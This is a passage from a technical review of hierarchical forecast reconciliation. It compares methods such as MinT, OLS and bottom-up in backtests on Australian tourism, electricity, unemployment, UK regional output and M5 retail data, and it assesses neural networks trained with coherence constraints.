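These experiments suggest that reconciliation improves accuracy mainly because the base forecasts contain different information, which the constraint helps to use. An invented sum improves forecasts even though its constraint only defines the sum, but it stops helping once the base forecasts come from the correct joint model. In the simulation by Nguyen and colleagues, the same constraint improved accuracy hardly at all or a great deal, depending on what one forecaster knew.

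But the parent's forecast of 100 can help correct the regional forecasts of 55 and 35 only because the forecaster knows that the regions sum to the country. Without that knowledge, the forecaster would have to learn from past data how the three series are related. OLS reconciliation needs no past data, and its guarantee for the total squared error depends only on additivity.

The constraint is also a useful restriction when the record is short. In Wickramasuriya's simulation without negative correlations, MinT with shrinkage beat free combination with 100 observations but not with 500. Both methods give forecasts that add up. MinT does better with little data because it considers only corrections based on the gaps between parent forecasts and the sums of their children's forecasts, so it has fewer coefficients to estimate. With more data, this restriction excludes useful information.

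Disagreement is not valuable in itself, because a gap of 10 between forecasts could mean that one forecaster has learned something important or has made a typing error. Past errors help to distinguish these cases if the same forecaster tends to be right, but they can't be used to identify a mistake that has never happened before.

### From simulated to real series

The design of a simulation can determine which method performs best. In Steinmeister and Pauly's design with correlated series, bottom-up forecasting lowered the error for the total by an average of 7% when the base forecasts came from exponential smoothing. In another of their designs, they added large errors to the bottom-level series that cancelled exactly in the total. Bottom-up forecasting then raised the total's error by 29%, while MinT lowered it by 3%. Both designs are reasonable, but neither shows how often real businesses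 have each kind of data.

Yang and colleagues ran the same method on simulated and real data, and anyone relying on the simulation would have chosen too many components of the wrong kind. In the simulation, random weights worked as well as principal components, and the error was still falling at 300 components. In the tourism data, principal components were clearly better, and the gains one month ahead stopped at around 150 components. In the US economic data, the error began to rise after 122 components, when the principal components ran out and random ones were added. With only a few components, forecasts 6 and 12 months ahead were worse than the base forecasts.

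Part of the reason may be that correlations in a simulation stay the same from the first month to the last, so a longer record always gives better weights. In real data, old errors may come from conditions that no longer hold, as when euro-area services prices became less correlated with the whole index. Nguyen and colleagues also use the true coefficients, which no forecaster has. Their 44% is what MinT could achieve with perfect weights and an unusually well-informed forecaster, and their 0.4% is the result when no forecaster knows more than the history of one series. A real organisation's forecasts could fall anywhere between these two cases, and only comparing them with actual outcomes can show where.

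## Backtests and competitions on real hierarchies

A fair test of additivity compares coherent forecasts with the base forecasts they replace at each level of the hierarchy. Several recent backtests do this with data that add up by construction.

### Australian tourism to 2019

Nguyen and colleagues ran such a test on the 112 monthly tourism series. They fitted ARIMA and exponential smoothing models to each series separately, using 120 months of data, and forecast the next 12 months. They repeated this, moving the 120-month window forward one month at a time, until the window ended in November 2019. The table shows how much each method changed the mean squared error of the base forecasts over all horizons from 1 to 12 months. MinT uses shrinkage here, and free combination uses ridge regression.

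| Base forecasts and level | Bottom-up | OLS | MinT | Free combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA: national total | +59.1% | +0.7% | +16.1% | −6.3% |
| ARIMA: states | +22.5% | −4.5% | +0.4% | −11.5% |
| ARIMA: zones | +4.0% | −6.8% | −7.2% | −15.1% |
| ARIMA: regions | 0.0% | −4.8% | −5.7% | −14.1% |
| ARIMA: average of all series | +34.2% | −2.4% | +6.0% | −9.9% |
| Exponential smoothing: national total | +34.4% | −0.4% | +10.4% | −7.0% |
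| Exponential smoothing: states | +13.6% | −0.2% | +2.3% | −6.6% |
| Exponential smoothing: zones | +2.5% | −3.5% | −3.2% | −7.5% |
| Exponential smoothing: regions | 0.0% | −2.9% | −3.2% | −7.1% |
| Exponential smoothing: average of all series | +20.6% | −1.1% | +4.8% | −7.0% |

OLS reconciliation lowered the average error at every horizon, as it must for geometric reasons. The reduction was only 2.4% with ARIMA and 1.1% with exponential smoothing, compared with the 31% expected if the errors were uncorrelated and equally large in every series. This suggests that most of the error in these forecasts comes from unpredictable changes in the data or from forecasting mistakes that add up just as the data do, and reconciliation can't correct either.

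MinT made the national forecast worse at all 12 horizons and the regional forecasts better at all 12, with both kinds of model. With known weights, it would not have made any series worse on average, but these weights were estimated from 120 months of errors. The 77 regional forecasts added up to a much worse national forecast than the direct one (see the bottom-up column). MinT probably made the national forecast worse by moving it too far towards that sum, while OLS hardly moved it.

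Whether MinT helped overall depends on how the series are weighted. National tourism is one of 112 series but accounts for 48% of the squared error of the ARIMA forecasts, while all 77 regions together account for 13%. The next table averages the ARIMA results for the four levels in three ways.

| Weight given to each level | Bottom-up | OLS | MinT | Free combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its share of the squared error (the usual average) | +34.2% | −2.4% | +6.0% | −9.9% |
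| Equal | +21.4% | −3.8% | +0.9% | −11.8% |
| Its number of series | +2.9% | −5.2% | −5.5% | −14.1% |

MinT goes from clearly harmful to slightly better than OLS, although the forecasts don't change. The first row, or just the national total, is the relevant measure for a ministry that budgets for the whole country. The last row is more relevant to an association of regional tourist offices.

Exponential smoothing gave better base forecasts than ARIMA, with a mean squared error 5.5% lower on average and 9% lower for the regions. Nguyen and colleagues think it captured trends and seasonal patterns better. Reconciliation had less error left to correct, so OLS and MinT improved the regional forecasts less than they had with ARIMA. For regional tourism, unreconciled exponential smoothing forecasts were more accurate than ARIMA forecasts reconciled with OLS or MinT.

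Free combination was the only method in the table that improved every level with both models. But its gains can't be attributed to additivity alone, since it can also improve forecasts that already add up. The figures come from the best of several versions that Nguyen and colleagues tried, which differed in the penalty, the scaling of the data and whether they included a constant. Among the six versions with a constant, the average gain ranged from 1.1% to 9.9% with ARIMA and from 4.6% to 7.0% with exponential smoothing. Someone choosing a version in advance should expect a result within those ranges.

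With ARIMA, the versions that kept all the base forecasts generally did better than those that dropped some. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that nearly every forecast contains a little information about the other series.

### Tourism data that end in 2016

Wang and colleagues tested their robust penalties on the same survey, using data only up to 2016. Their hierarchy has 105 series, because they removed regions that duplicate a zone. They started with a window of 96 months of data and expanded it one month at a time.

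With ARIMA base forecasts, MinT with shrinkage lowered the root mean squared error over horizons of 1 to 12 months by 10.0% for the national total and for states, 9.0% for zones and 7.8% for regions. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, the same method, also with ARIMA base forecasts, raised the national root mean squared error by 7.8% (equivalent to the 16.1% rise in mean squared error).

The results for bottom-up forecasting changed just as much. It lowered the national error by 2.4% in the data to 2016 but raised it by 26% in the data to 2019. The regional forecasts must therefore have been much more informative about the national total in the earlier test. The three extra years, the different training windows or the details of model fitting could explain the difference. If the extra years are the reason, a forecaster who adopted MinT in 2016 because of results like the earlier ones would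 have been disappointed.

With exponential smoothing, MinT lowered the error one month ahead by 6% to 11% at every level. But six months ahead, it raised the error by 9% for the national total, 17% for states and 9% for zones, and left it almost unchanged for regions. One possible reason is that MinT's weights for every horizon came from the errors of one-month-ahead forecasts. The errors that series share six months ahead may be quite different.

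Wang and colleagues' equally weighted penalty on absolute adjustments improved accuracy at every level when the base forecasts came from exponential smoothing. It lowered the regional error by 5.1%, compared with 1.1% for standard OLS. But with ARIMA forecasts, it raised the regional error by 1.0%, while MinT with shrinkage did better at every level.

Combining the absolute-value penalty with structural scaling gave almost exactly the same errors as bottom-up forecasting. This version divides each adjustment by the assumed typical size of that series' errors, then adds up the results to get the penalty. The parent has the largest assumed errors, so adjusting it adds the least to the penalty. Squared adjustments would still spread the gap between the parent forecast and the sum of its children's forecasts over several series, but with absolute adjustments the penalty is smallest when only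 the parent moves. The method therefore keeps the bottom-level forecasts and replaces each parent forecast with the sum of those below it.

Adding estimated correlations to the absolute-value penalty was far worse, raising the national error by 180% with exponential smoothing. The penalty limits the effect of a few bad forecasts, but it doesn't necessarily protect against a badly estimated covariance matrix.

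### Electricity and unemployment

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation*, tested reconciliation on two other Australian datasets. The first has 23 daily series of electricity generation, from June 2019 to June 2020. It splits total generation into renewable and non-renewable sources, then into categories such as wind, solar, coal and gas. They made ARIMA forecasts up to seven days ahead from 67 starting dates. The table gives the change in root mean squared error, with the best of the paper's new methods in the last column.

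| Level | Bottom-up | OLS | MinT with shrinkage | Best new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total generation | +28.8% | −0.2% | −0.3% | −0.8% |
| Renewable and non-renewable | +5.0% | −2.0% | −4.3% | −4.4% |
| Energy category | −0.9% | −3.2% | −7.5% | −7.8% |
| Detailed source | 0.0% | −0.2% | −2.7% | −3.0% |
| All series | +4.7% | −1.6% | −4.2% | −4.4% |

Total generation has a smaller error than renewable and non-renewable generation do on average, even though it is their sum. Generation has to match demand, so power stations burn less coal and gas when there is more wind, and surprises in the parts partly cancel in the total. This makes the total's own forecast hard to improve but useful for correcting the forecasts beneath it, which matches the pattern in the table and the simulations in which reconciliation helped more when some of the surprises were negatively correlated.

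The second dataset has 63 monthly unemployment series from January 2010 to July 2023. It splits the unemployed by how long they have been looking for work, by state or territory, and by both. The ARIMA forecasts ran up to 12 months ahead from 21 starting dates.

| Level | Bottom-up | OLS | MinT with shrinkage | Best new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total unemployment | +70.7% | +10.5% | +28.8% | +10.8% |
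| By length of job search | −8.5% | −23.6% | −23.2% | −26.2% |
| By state or territory | +19.0% | −5.4% | −5.2% | −13.4% |
| By both | 0.0% | −8.8% | −10.4% | −11.3% |
| All series | +27.1% | −7.6% | −0.4% | −10.1% |

These are some of the largest gains in any of the tests, but every method made the forecast of total unemployment worse, increasing its error by 10% to 29%. The lower-level forecasts added up to a very poor forecast of the total, and every method moved the total forecast towards that sum to some extent. Li and colleagues suggest that there was little room for improvement because the total is already smooth, which could explain the lack of a gain but not the increase in error.

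The timing may have made this worse, because the test period was the last fifth of the data. It began around the end of 2020, so the models had to forecast the recovery from the pandemic. The forecasts start from 21 dates and run up to a year ahead, so they overlap heavily and cover little more than one episode.

The paper's new methods build on a proof that MinT combines the direct forecast of each bottom-level series with indirect forecasts of it, one for each parent series in the hierarchy. Electricity has eight parent series, so each bottom-level series has nine forecasts. Li and colleagues borrow a safeguard from ordinary forecast averaging, which pulls the weights towards equality. They also change shrinkage to pull the correlations between errors towards the pattern that would result if all the series shared one source of error, instead of towards zero.

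The new covariance estimate made little difference for electricity, but for unemployment it raised MinT's overall gain from 0.4% to 9.0%. Unemployment forecasts probably share a large source of error, since a recession or recovery affects every state. Making the weights more equal added another percentage point. But the paper compares 20 versions of its framework, so the best version's lead over the next few means little.

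### National and regional output

GDP can be calculated from incomes or from spending, so it is the total of two different hierarchies. In 2020, Athanasopoulos, Gamakumara and colleagues tested reconciliation on both for Australia, in a book chapter also called *Hierarchical Forecasting*. The 95 quarterly series include residual items that make each side add up to GDP. Reconciliation improved overall accuracy for both single-number forecasts and forecasts of the whole range of outcomes.

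The evidence for regional output is less favourable. The United Kingdom publishes regional accounts once a year, 12 months late, so a government planning a budget has to forecast both the current year and the next. In *Does It Add Up?*, Blagov and Krause (2026) forecast growth in the 12 UK regions with a large vector autoregression that also estimates the missing quarterly figures. They reconciled the forecasts with MinT and scored them over the 29 years to 2019.

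In forecasts for the current year, reconciliation changed the root mean squared error by between −2% and +4%, depending on the region, with an average increase of 0.6%. In forecasts for the next year, the error fell by 7% in the South East but rose by 20% in Yorkshire and 40% in the North East, and it rose by 3.6% on average across regions. Blagov and Krause nevertheless conclude that reconciliation improves both point forecasts and forecasts of the whole distribution.

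The second half of that conclusion has better support. Blagov and Krause scored the predicted distributions with the *continuous ranked probability score*, which rewards a forecast for putting high probability close to the actual value. For the current year, the score improved by about 3% on average, with statistically significant gains in 8 of the 12 regions. For the next year, it improved by 21% in Wales but worsened by 20% in the North East. They explain that each simulated future from the model can violate the constraint badly. These violations largely cancel in the central forecast, so reconciliation changes the distribution more than its centre.

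Their significance tests can show that reconciled forecasts are significantly better, but not that they are significantly worse, so the 40% increase in the North East has no asterisk.

The constraint itself may have caused that increase. Regional output adds up to national output, but regional growth rates add up to the national rate only if each is weighted by the region's size. Blagov and Krause give all 12 regions the same weight, although London's economy is several times larger than the North East's. They also built this constraint directly into the model's forecasts, without MinT. For the North East, the error of the reconciled forecasts was only 3% higher than that of these constrained forecasts. The constrained forecasts must therefore have been about 36% worse than the unconstrained ones, so badly estimated MinT weights can't be the main problem. The UK test is better evidence about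 the risk of a slightly wrong constraint than about the effect of true additivity.

For Germany, Blagov and Krause used weights that vary by state and over time. They compared one large model of all 16 states with five smaller models: one for the whole country, one for each of the three largest states, and one for the remaining 13. The smaller models could use local data, such as a state's industrial orders, but their forecasts were less consistent with each other. The national growth forecast sometimes differed from the weighted average of the state forecasts by more than 0.3 percentage points.

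After reconciliation, the smaller models had a lower error for the current year in 15 of the 16 states, by 14% on average. For the next year, their error was about 3% higher. Both sets of forecasts were reconciled, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of reconciliation. Blagov and Krause say the gain comes mainly from better base forecasts. Reconciliation is still useful here because it lets each state have its own model while keeping the 16 forecasts consistent with the national one. The government of North Rhine-Westphalia already uses its own model for forecasts that feed into federal fiscal planning.

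### Retail sales and the M5 competition

The M5 competition of 2020 is the best-known contest on hierarchical data. More than 5,000 teams forecast daily sales at Walmart for the next 28 days. The data covered 3,049 products in ten stores in three US states, which gives 30,490 series at the bottom level and 42,840 across all 12 levels. *M5 accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2022) describes the results.

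To keep large series from dominating the score, the organisers divided each series' root mean squared error by the typical day-to-day change in its past sales. Within each level, products with higher sales revenue counted for more, and the 12 levels counted equally. Total sales, a single series, therefore had the same weight as all 30,490 product-store series together. In the usual average for the tourism data, by contrast, the total gets half the weight because its errors are large.

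Each team submitted forecasts only for the bottom level, and the organisers added them up, so every entry was coherent regardless of how the team made its forecasts. The table compares the two leading entries with the organisers' best simple benchmark, which added up exponential smoothing forecasts for each product in each store. Lower scores are better.

| Entry | Total sales | Product in a store | Average of 12 levels |
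|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 0.199 | 0.884 | 0.520 |
| Second place | 0.186 | 0.907 | 0.528 |
| Best benchmark | 0.426 | 0.915 | 0.671 |

The winner averaged forecasts from several sets of decision-tree models. Each model learned from many products at once, such as all those in one store or department. The winner's error was 53% lower than the benchmark's for total sales but only 3% lower for single products in single stores. Small improvements in the product forecasts can add up to a large improvement in the total if they remove a mistake that thousands of series share, such as the wrong response to a holiday.

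The second-placed entry came closer to reconciliation. It also used decision trees for the bottom level, but it adjusted their forecasts with multipliers to bring their sums nearer to a neural network's forecasts for the top five levels. It forecast total sales more accurately than the winner but was less accurate at the bottom level. This is consistent with top-level information improving top-level forecasts the most, but the two entries also differed in many other ways.

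M5 shows that bottom-up forecasting can be very accurate if the bottom-level models share information. It can't show whether additivity improves accuracy, because there were no incoherent entries to compare with. The winner's success also doesn't prove that bottom-up forecasting is better than reconciliation, since a team could reconcile its forecasts and submit only the bottom level.

A retailer with many hierarchies could also choose a different method for each. In *Model selection in reconciling hierarchical time series* (2022), Abolghasemi, Hyndman and colleagues trained a classifier to choose between bottom-up, top-down and reconciliation, based on features of the series. This gave significantly more accurate forecasts than using one standard method throughout, especially at the lower levels. All these methods make the forecasts add up, so the result helps a forecaster who has already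 decided that they should.

### Influenza forecasts

Most of these backtests reconcile forecasts that the researchers made themselves. *Improving probabilistic infectious disease forecasting through coherence* (Gibson, Moran and colleagues, 2021) instead reconciles forecasts from many teams' models. The teams took part in a challenge run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to forecast the percentage of doctor visits that are for influenza-like illness, both nationally and by region. The national percentage is an average of the regional ones, weighted by population, but many models forecast each area independently.

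Gibson and colleagues adjusted the predicted distributions to respect that average. Over several flu seasons, this increased the forecast skill of 79% of the models. The models came from different teams and used different methods, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of base forecast. But they all forecast the same epidemics, so they aren't independent trials. The percentage also doesn't show how large the improvements were.

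### Which forecasts improve

The next table compares the Australian backtests on the same scale. It shows the change in root mean squared error, averaged over all the horizons in each test, for the total and for the most detailed level. MinT uses shrinkage throughout.

| Data and base forecasts | Total: bottom-up | Total: OLS | Total: MinT | Detailed level: OLS | Detailed level: MinT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
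| Tourism to 2019, ARIMA | +26.1% | +0.3% | +7.8% | −2.4% | −2.9% |
| Tourism to 2019, exponential smoothing | +15.9% | −0.2% | +5.1% | −1.5% | −1.6% |
| Tourism to 2016, ARIMA | −2.4% | −0.6% | −10.0% | +0.8% | −7.8% |
| Tourism to 2016, exponential smoothing | −0.7% | −0.4% | +7.1% | −1.1% | −0.1% |
| Electricity, ARIMA | +28.8% | −0.2% | −0.3% | −0.2% | −2.7% |
| Unemployment, ARIMA | +70.7% | +10.5% | +28.8% | −8.8% | −10.4% |

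The detailed forecasts usually improve. MinT improved them in all six rows and OLS in five, mostly by a few percent. The middle levels often gain more. In the electricity data, for example, MinT improved forecasts for the energy categories more than those for the total or the detailed sources.

For the total, however, OLS changed the error by less than 1% in five of the six rows. MinT increased it in four, each time by more than 5%. Bottom-up was much worse than the total's own forecast in four rows. A forecaster who mainly needs the total should therefore use past data to compare its direct forecast with the sum of the detailed forecasts. If the sum has been much less accurate, MinT with estimated weights is risky, though it can still work well, as it did on the electricity data.

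Comparing ARIMA with exponential smoothing suggests that reconciliation helps poor base forecasts more, as theory predicts. In the tourism data to 2019, ARIMA had larger errors at every level, and OLS and MinT both reduced its regional error more than they reduced that of exponential smoothing. In the UK, the base forecasts came from a joint model that already included every region and respected the constraint in past data, and reconciliation did not improve the average point forecast. Reconciliation also needs better information elsewhere in the hierarchy. For total unemployment, the lower-level series provided worse information than the total's own forecast.

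### Weak points in the evidence

Much of this evidence comes from very few datasets. Four of the six rows in the last table use the same tourism survey. Hyndman and colleagues also used Australian tourism data when they introduced OLS reconciliation, as did Yang and colleagues for their invented sums and Zhang and colleagues for their random groups. Researchers developing each new method could learn from how earlier ones did on these data. A method that failed on them would also have been less likely to be published, so the published results probably overstate how well new methods would do on unfamiliar data.

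Results vary even on a heavily used dataset. MinT with ARIMA makes the national forecast better in one of the two tourism tests and worse in the other, and the difference is large. Averages over a hundred starting dates are less precise than they look, because forecasts made a month apart for the same year share most of their errors.

Papers on reconciliation often stress that it beats bottom-up and top-down forecasting, which is much easier than beating the base forecasts. For total unemployment, MinT's error was 25% lower than bottom-up's but 29% higher than that of the total's own unadjusted forecast. Bottom-up may be the right comparison for a business that must have coherent forecasts and so can't use the unadjusted ones, but that comparison doesn't measure whether making forecasts add up improves accuracy.

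Most of the backtests also use base forecasts that software produced automatically, each from the history of a single series. Li and colleagues acknowledge that in practice people often use judgement to choose a model. A company's planners may know about a promotion or a lost customer, and different departments may know different things. Reconciliation could then help much more than it does in these tests, as it did in the simulation with one well-informed forecaster. It could also spread one department's excessive optimism to other departments' forecasts. To find out which is more common, researchers would need archives of the forecasts that organisations made, recorded before anyone adjusted them.

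## Models trained with the constraint built in

When a neural network has the sums built in and is scored during training only on forecasts that add up, the constraint affects what the network learns, which reconciling the forecasts afterwards can't do. The clearest test of whether this improves accuracy is to train the same network with and without the constraint. Papers on these models often emphasise comparisons with older models that also differ in their inputs, architecture and training, so those comparisons can't isolate the effect of additivity.

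### A projection layer at the end of the network

Rangapuram, Werner and colleagues (2021) introduced Hier-E2E in *End-to-End Learning of Coherent Probabilistic Forecasts for Hierarchical Time Series*. *New take on hierarchical time series forecasting improves accuracy*, an AWS article by several of the same researchers, describes the steps. The network takes the history of all the series and predicts a mean and a variance for each one's next value. It then draws random numbers from a standard normal distribution and uses these means and variances to turn them into sample forecasts. A final layer moves each sample to the nearest coherent set of values, as OLS reconciliation does. Training scores these coherent samples against the actual values and adjusts the network to improve the score.

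An example without the randomness shows how the layer changes training. Suppose the network's raw outputs are 100 for the country, 55 for North and 35 for South, and the actual values are 90, 55 and 35. Without the layer, only the country's forecast is wrong, so training lowers only that one. With the layer, the forecasts become 96.67, 58.33 and 38.33, which are all too high, so training lowers all three raw outputs. If these fall to 93.33, 51.67 and 31.67, the final forecasts are exactly right, although the raw output for the country is still 10 more than the sum of those for North and South. Training doesn't reduce this gap because the layer removes it. The raw outputs are then no longer forecasts themselves, so a fair comparison requires retraining the network without the layer.

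The layer also changes the predicted spread. Suppose surprises in the two regions are independent and each have a variance of 2, so the country's have a variance of 4. A network without the layer has learned this correctly, but it samples each series separately, so the samples rarely add up. Projecting them onto the nearest coherent set cuts the variances to 2.2 for the country and 1.6 for each region, which makes the forecasts overconfident. A network trained with the layer can compensate by raising the country's raw variance to 8, which gives the correct variances of 4, 2 and 2 after projection.

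AWS reported that Hier-E2E's error was 6% to 19% lower than that of the best of nine earlier models on four of five datasets. The researchers argue that making forecasts add up improves accuracy because the levels then share information, and that the lowest level benefits consistently. But those percentages come from comparisons with different models, so they don't show how much of the improvement is due to the constraint.

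Utkarsh, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints*, later tested Hier-E2E against DeepVAR, the unconstrained network it is built on. Their own method, ProbHardE2E, projects the predicted means and variances instead of samples. The datasets cover Australian employment, Australian tourism at two levels of detail, San Francisco Bay Area road traffic and views of Wikipedia articles. The table shows the change in the continuous ranked probability score relative to plain DeepVAR. Lower scores are better.

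| Dataset | Projection after training only | Hier-E2E | ProbHardE2E, equal weights | ProbHardE2E, weighted by variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | +19.9% | +32.2% | −25.1% | −5.5% |
| Tourism | +8.9% | +11.5% | −10.9% | +6.9% |
| Detailed tourism | +11.9% | +2.0% | −1.1% | −1.8% |
| Traffic | +77.5% | +4.5% | +51.5% | +37.5% |
| Wikipedia | +15.4% | −5.6% | −5.9% | −7.5% |

Projecting the forecasts only after training made them worse on all five datasets, and both versions of ProbHardE2E beat that approach on every one. Overconfidence like that in the variance example could explain this. But plain DeepVAR beat Hier-E2E on four datasets, and it beat every coherent version on the traffic data.

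Even these comparisons mix the effect of the constraint with other differences in training. Hier-E2E and the equal-weight version of ProbHardE2E use the same projection, but they train on different losses and only Hier-E2E draws samples during training. On the employment data, Hier-E2E was 32% worse than DeepVAR, though its result is very imprecise (50.5 ± 20.6), and the equal-weight ProbHardE2E was 25% better. Details of training therefore seem to matter at least as much as additivity.

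### Learning the projection

Hier-E2E's layer treats all series equally, like OLS reconciliation. In *Learning Optimal Projection for Forecast Reconciliation of Hierarchical Time Series*, Tsiourvas, Sun and colleagues (2024) learn the weights during training. One version of their method learns a weighting matrix like MinT's. A more flexible version learns **G**, the matrix that turns the raw outputs into bottom-level forecasts, and uses a heavy penalty to make **G** leave coherent forecasts unchanged.

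This paper's comparison is more useful because it trains the same two networks, TimesNet and Autoformer, without reconciliation, with Hier-E2E's fixed projection, and with the learned projections. The table shows the change in root mean squared error relative to the unreconciled network, averaged over ten training runs. "Learned" refers to the more flexible version of the learned projection.

| Dataset | TimesNet, fixed | TimesNet, learned | Autoformer, fixed | Autoformer, learned |
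|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | −7.2% | −10.6% | −9.1% | −19.9% |
| Traffic | −0.5% | −3.2% | −32.4% | −36.0% |
| Wikipedia | −0.2% | −0.8% | +0.4% | −0.2% |
| Tourism | +0.9% | −1.1% | −0.7% | −2.8% |
| Detailed tourism | −1.3% | −2.6% | −5.9% | −10.9% |

The learned projection lowered the average error in all ten comparisons and the fixed one in eight. But most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. If the runs are independent, only four of the 20 changes exceed twice their standard error. All four are for Autoformer, on the traffic data with either projection and on the employment and detailed tourism data with the learned one. The choice of network can matter far more than the constraint. On the employment data, Autoformer with the learned projection had almost twice the error of TimesNet with no constraint.

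Some of the gain doesn't require training with the constraint. On the traffic data, ordinary reconciliation after training, with variance scaling, lowered Autoformer's error from 1.11 to 0.79. Training with the fixed projection lowered it to 0.75, and training with the learned projection lowered it to 0.71. Reconciling afterwards achieved four fifths of the largest improvement.

Tsiourvas and colleagues also dropped the requirement that coherent forecasts stay unchanged. The forecasts still added up, but the average error was higher in all ten comparisons. The extra restriction seems to help when data are scarce, as in the simulations that compared MinT with free combination on short records.

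A better projection is unlikely to improve single-number forecasts much if the network ends in a linear layer, as many do. Such a layer calculates every output as a weighted sum of the same internal features. A projection is also linear, so the two together are equivalent to one linear layer that forecasts the bottom-level series, followed by addition. Learning the projection therefore doesn't enlarge the set of forecasts the network can produce, though it may help training find better ones. The equivalence fails if the network rescales each series separately at the end or also predicts the spread.

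Learned projections can also magnify errors. For Autoformer, the largest singular value of the flexible projection averaged 3.5 on the employment data and 12.6 on detailed tourism, so in the worst case the projection would multiply the total squared error by about 12 and 158, respectively. Training discourages this on past data, but an unusual month could still produce large errors.

### Forecasting only the children

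A network can also guarantee additivity by forecasting only the joint distribution of the bottom-level series. It draws samples from that distribution and adds up the series within each sample to get the parents' values.

*Probabilistic Hierarchical Forecasting with Deep Poisson Mixtures* (2021), by Olivares, Meetei and colleagues, does this for counts. The network predicts several scenarios, each with a probability and an average count for every child. Suppose a chain has two stores, and quiet and busy days are equally likely. The stores sell an average of 2 and 1 units on a quiet day, and 6 and 3 on a busy one. Within each scenario, their sales follow independent *Poisson distributions*, a standard model for counts in which the variance equals the mean. The chain's average is 3 on a quiet day and 9 on a busy one. Because both stores tend to be busy together, the variance of the chain's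 sales is 15, while the stores' variances sum to 11.

CLOVER, a later design, uses continuous distributions. Négiar, Olivares and colleagues (2023), in *CLOVER*, generate each child's value as

$$
\hat{y}_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i z_i + \sum_k F_{ik}\,\varepsilon_k,
$$

where $\mu_i$ is the predicted mean, $z_i$ is random noise that affects only child *i*, and the $\varepsilon_k$ are random shocks that all the children share. The network predicts $\mu_i$, $\sigma_i$ and the weights $F_{ik}$. It then replaces negative values with zero, adds up the children and scores every series in the hierarchy. Scoring the parents gives the network a reason to learn how the children move together, since this determines the parents' spread.

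Averaged over five training runs, CLOVER's error was lower than the best alternative's by 54% on traffic, 28% on grocery sales and 4% to 10% on tourism and Wikipedia. On the employment data, the smallest dataset, it was about 10% higher. These comparisons are all with different models. Négiar and colleagues also ran two experiments on the traffic data, each changing one part of CLOVER. Letting the network combine the histories of different series improved accuracy by 66%, and training on the continuous ranked probability score instead of the likelihood improved it by nearly 60%. Either change could account for CLOVER's whole lead on that dataset, and neither experiment removed the constraint. Removing it would have meant giving the same network separate outputs for the parents.

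On the detailed tourism data, CLOVER's error for the national total was 11% higher than that of ARIMA forecasts that didn't add up, but its error at the most detailed geographic level was 18% lower. The two models differ in many ways besides additivity, but a forecast made directly for the total was also hard to beat in the backtests of ordinary reconciliation.

*End-to-end probabilistic hierarchical forecasting of large hierarchies via probabilistic top-down* (2026) forecasts a few smooth series near the top of the hierarchy, reconciles those forecasts and splits the results into coherent samples for the bottom level. Despite the term "end-to-end" in the title, the method fits a separate model to each selected series, so the constraint doesn't affect what those models learn.

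### Scoring the sums

A model that forecasts only the children can produce coherent forecasts without using the parents in training. *Hierarchical Forecasting at Scale* (2023), by Sprangers and colleagues, trains this kind of model with a loss that also includes errors in the sums, across series and over time.

If the forecasts for two stores are each 2 too high, the ordinary squared loss is 4 + 4 = 8. It is also 8 if one is 2 too high and the other 2 too low. Adding the squared error of the total raises the loss to 24 in the first case and leaves it at 8 in the second. The new loss therefore penalises mistakes that stores share, such as a wrong response to a holiday, more than mistakes that cancel out.

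Scoring the sums as well as the children in the training loss would make no difference with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, because the conditional expectations minimise the squared error of the children and of every sum. It matters when the model can't produce those expectations and improving the forecasts at one level increases the errors at another. Comparing models trained with and without the sums in the loss can show whether scoring them helps, but not whether coherent forecasts are better than incoherent ones, since both models produce forecasts that add up.

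### Categories that overlap

*ProCAST* (Xue, Dong and colleagues, AAAI 2026) covers retailers that forecast sales only by category, where one product may belong to several categories. Suppose category A contains products 1 and 2, B contains products 2 and 3, and C contains all three. Since sales can't be negative, C's sales must be at least as large as A's and B's individually, but no larger than their sum. Forecasts of 60, 50 and 100 for A, B and C are therefore possible, but 50, 40 and 100 are not, because A and B add up to only 90.

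ProCAST adjusts forecasts from a model that is already trained. Its basic version finds the nonnegative product sales whose category totals are closest to the forecasts. In the impossible case, the totals become 53.33, 43.33 and 96.67. Xue and colleagues prove that this adjustment can't increase the total squared error. The basic version needs no product data, only a list of which products belong to which categories.

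Xue and colleagues tested the projection on 22 forecasting models, with five random seeds each. For 14 overlapping categories at a British online retailer, its basic version left the reported root mean squared error unchanged for 19 models. On exchange rates that they had altered to fit an overlapping structure, the error fell by less than 1% for 20 models. The constraint is true but seldom informative, because a reasonable forecast is much closer to the possible values than a random point is. This limits the relevance of the figure they stress, that fewer than 0.2% of randomly chosen points satisfied the constraint in one of their datasets.

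A second version, which Xue and colleagues call oblique projection, lowered the error by an average of 5.2% for the retailer and 7.1% for the exchange rates. The retailer's average includes a 37% reduction for one very poor model, and the median was just under 4%. This version fits a matrix that brings forecasts for the last 72 time steps as close as possible to the actual values. It can therefore correct ordinary bias even in forecasts that already satisfy the constraint. Replacing the matrix with more complex networks gave worse results. They didn't fit the same correction without the constraint.

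They also argue that oblique projection can't raise the expected error. Their proof assumes that the matrix that best fits the recent past will also be best for the future, which estimation error makes unlikely. In their test on the retailer's data, the error was volatile with fewer than 40 days of history and rose again with more than 80.

### Learning additivity from data

A single network trained on all the series may produce forecasts that add up without a constraint. If it ends in a linear layer and training minimises the squared error completely, that layer is a least-squares regression of every series on the same features, so its forecasts add up exactly, as they do in ordinary regressions with identical predictors. In practice, forecasters often stop training early, rescale each series separately or use another loss, and any of these can produce forecasts that don't add up. Plain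 DeepVAR, which models all the series together, violated the sums on all five datasets that Utkarsh and colleagues used.

Many large models instead apply one function to each series' own history. More training data doesn't remove the gap between their parent forecast and the sum of their child forecasts, because even correct forecasts from separate histories can fail to add up, as they did in the artificial hierarchy with a hidden common factor. Reconciliation could still improve these models' forecasts, if only slightly.

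A built-in constraint plausibly matters less as the training set grows, but the existing comparisons can't confirm this. Each series in the datasets that Tsiourvas and colleagues used has between 36 and 366 observations. A better test would train one network, with and without the constraint, on increasing portions of a large dataset, such as the more than 340,000 grocery series in the CLOVER paper.

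### Pretrained models

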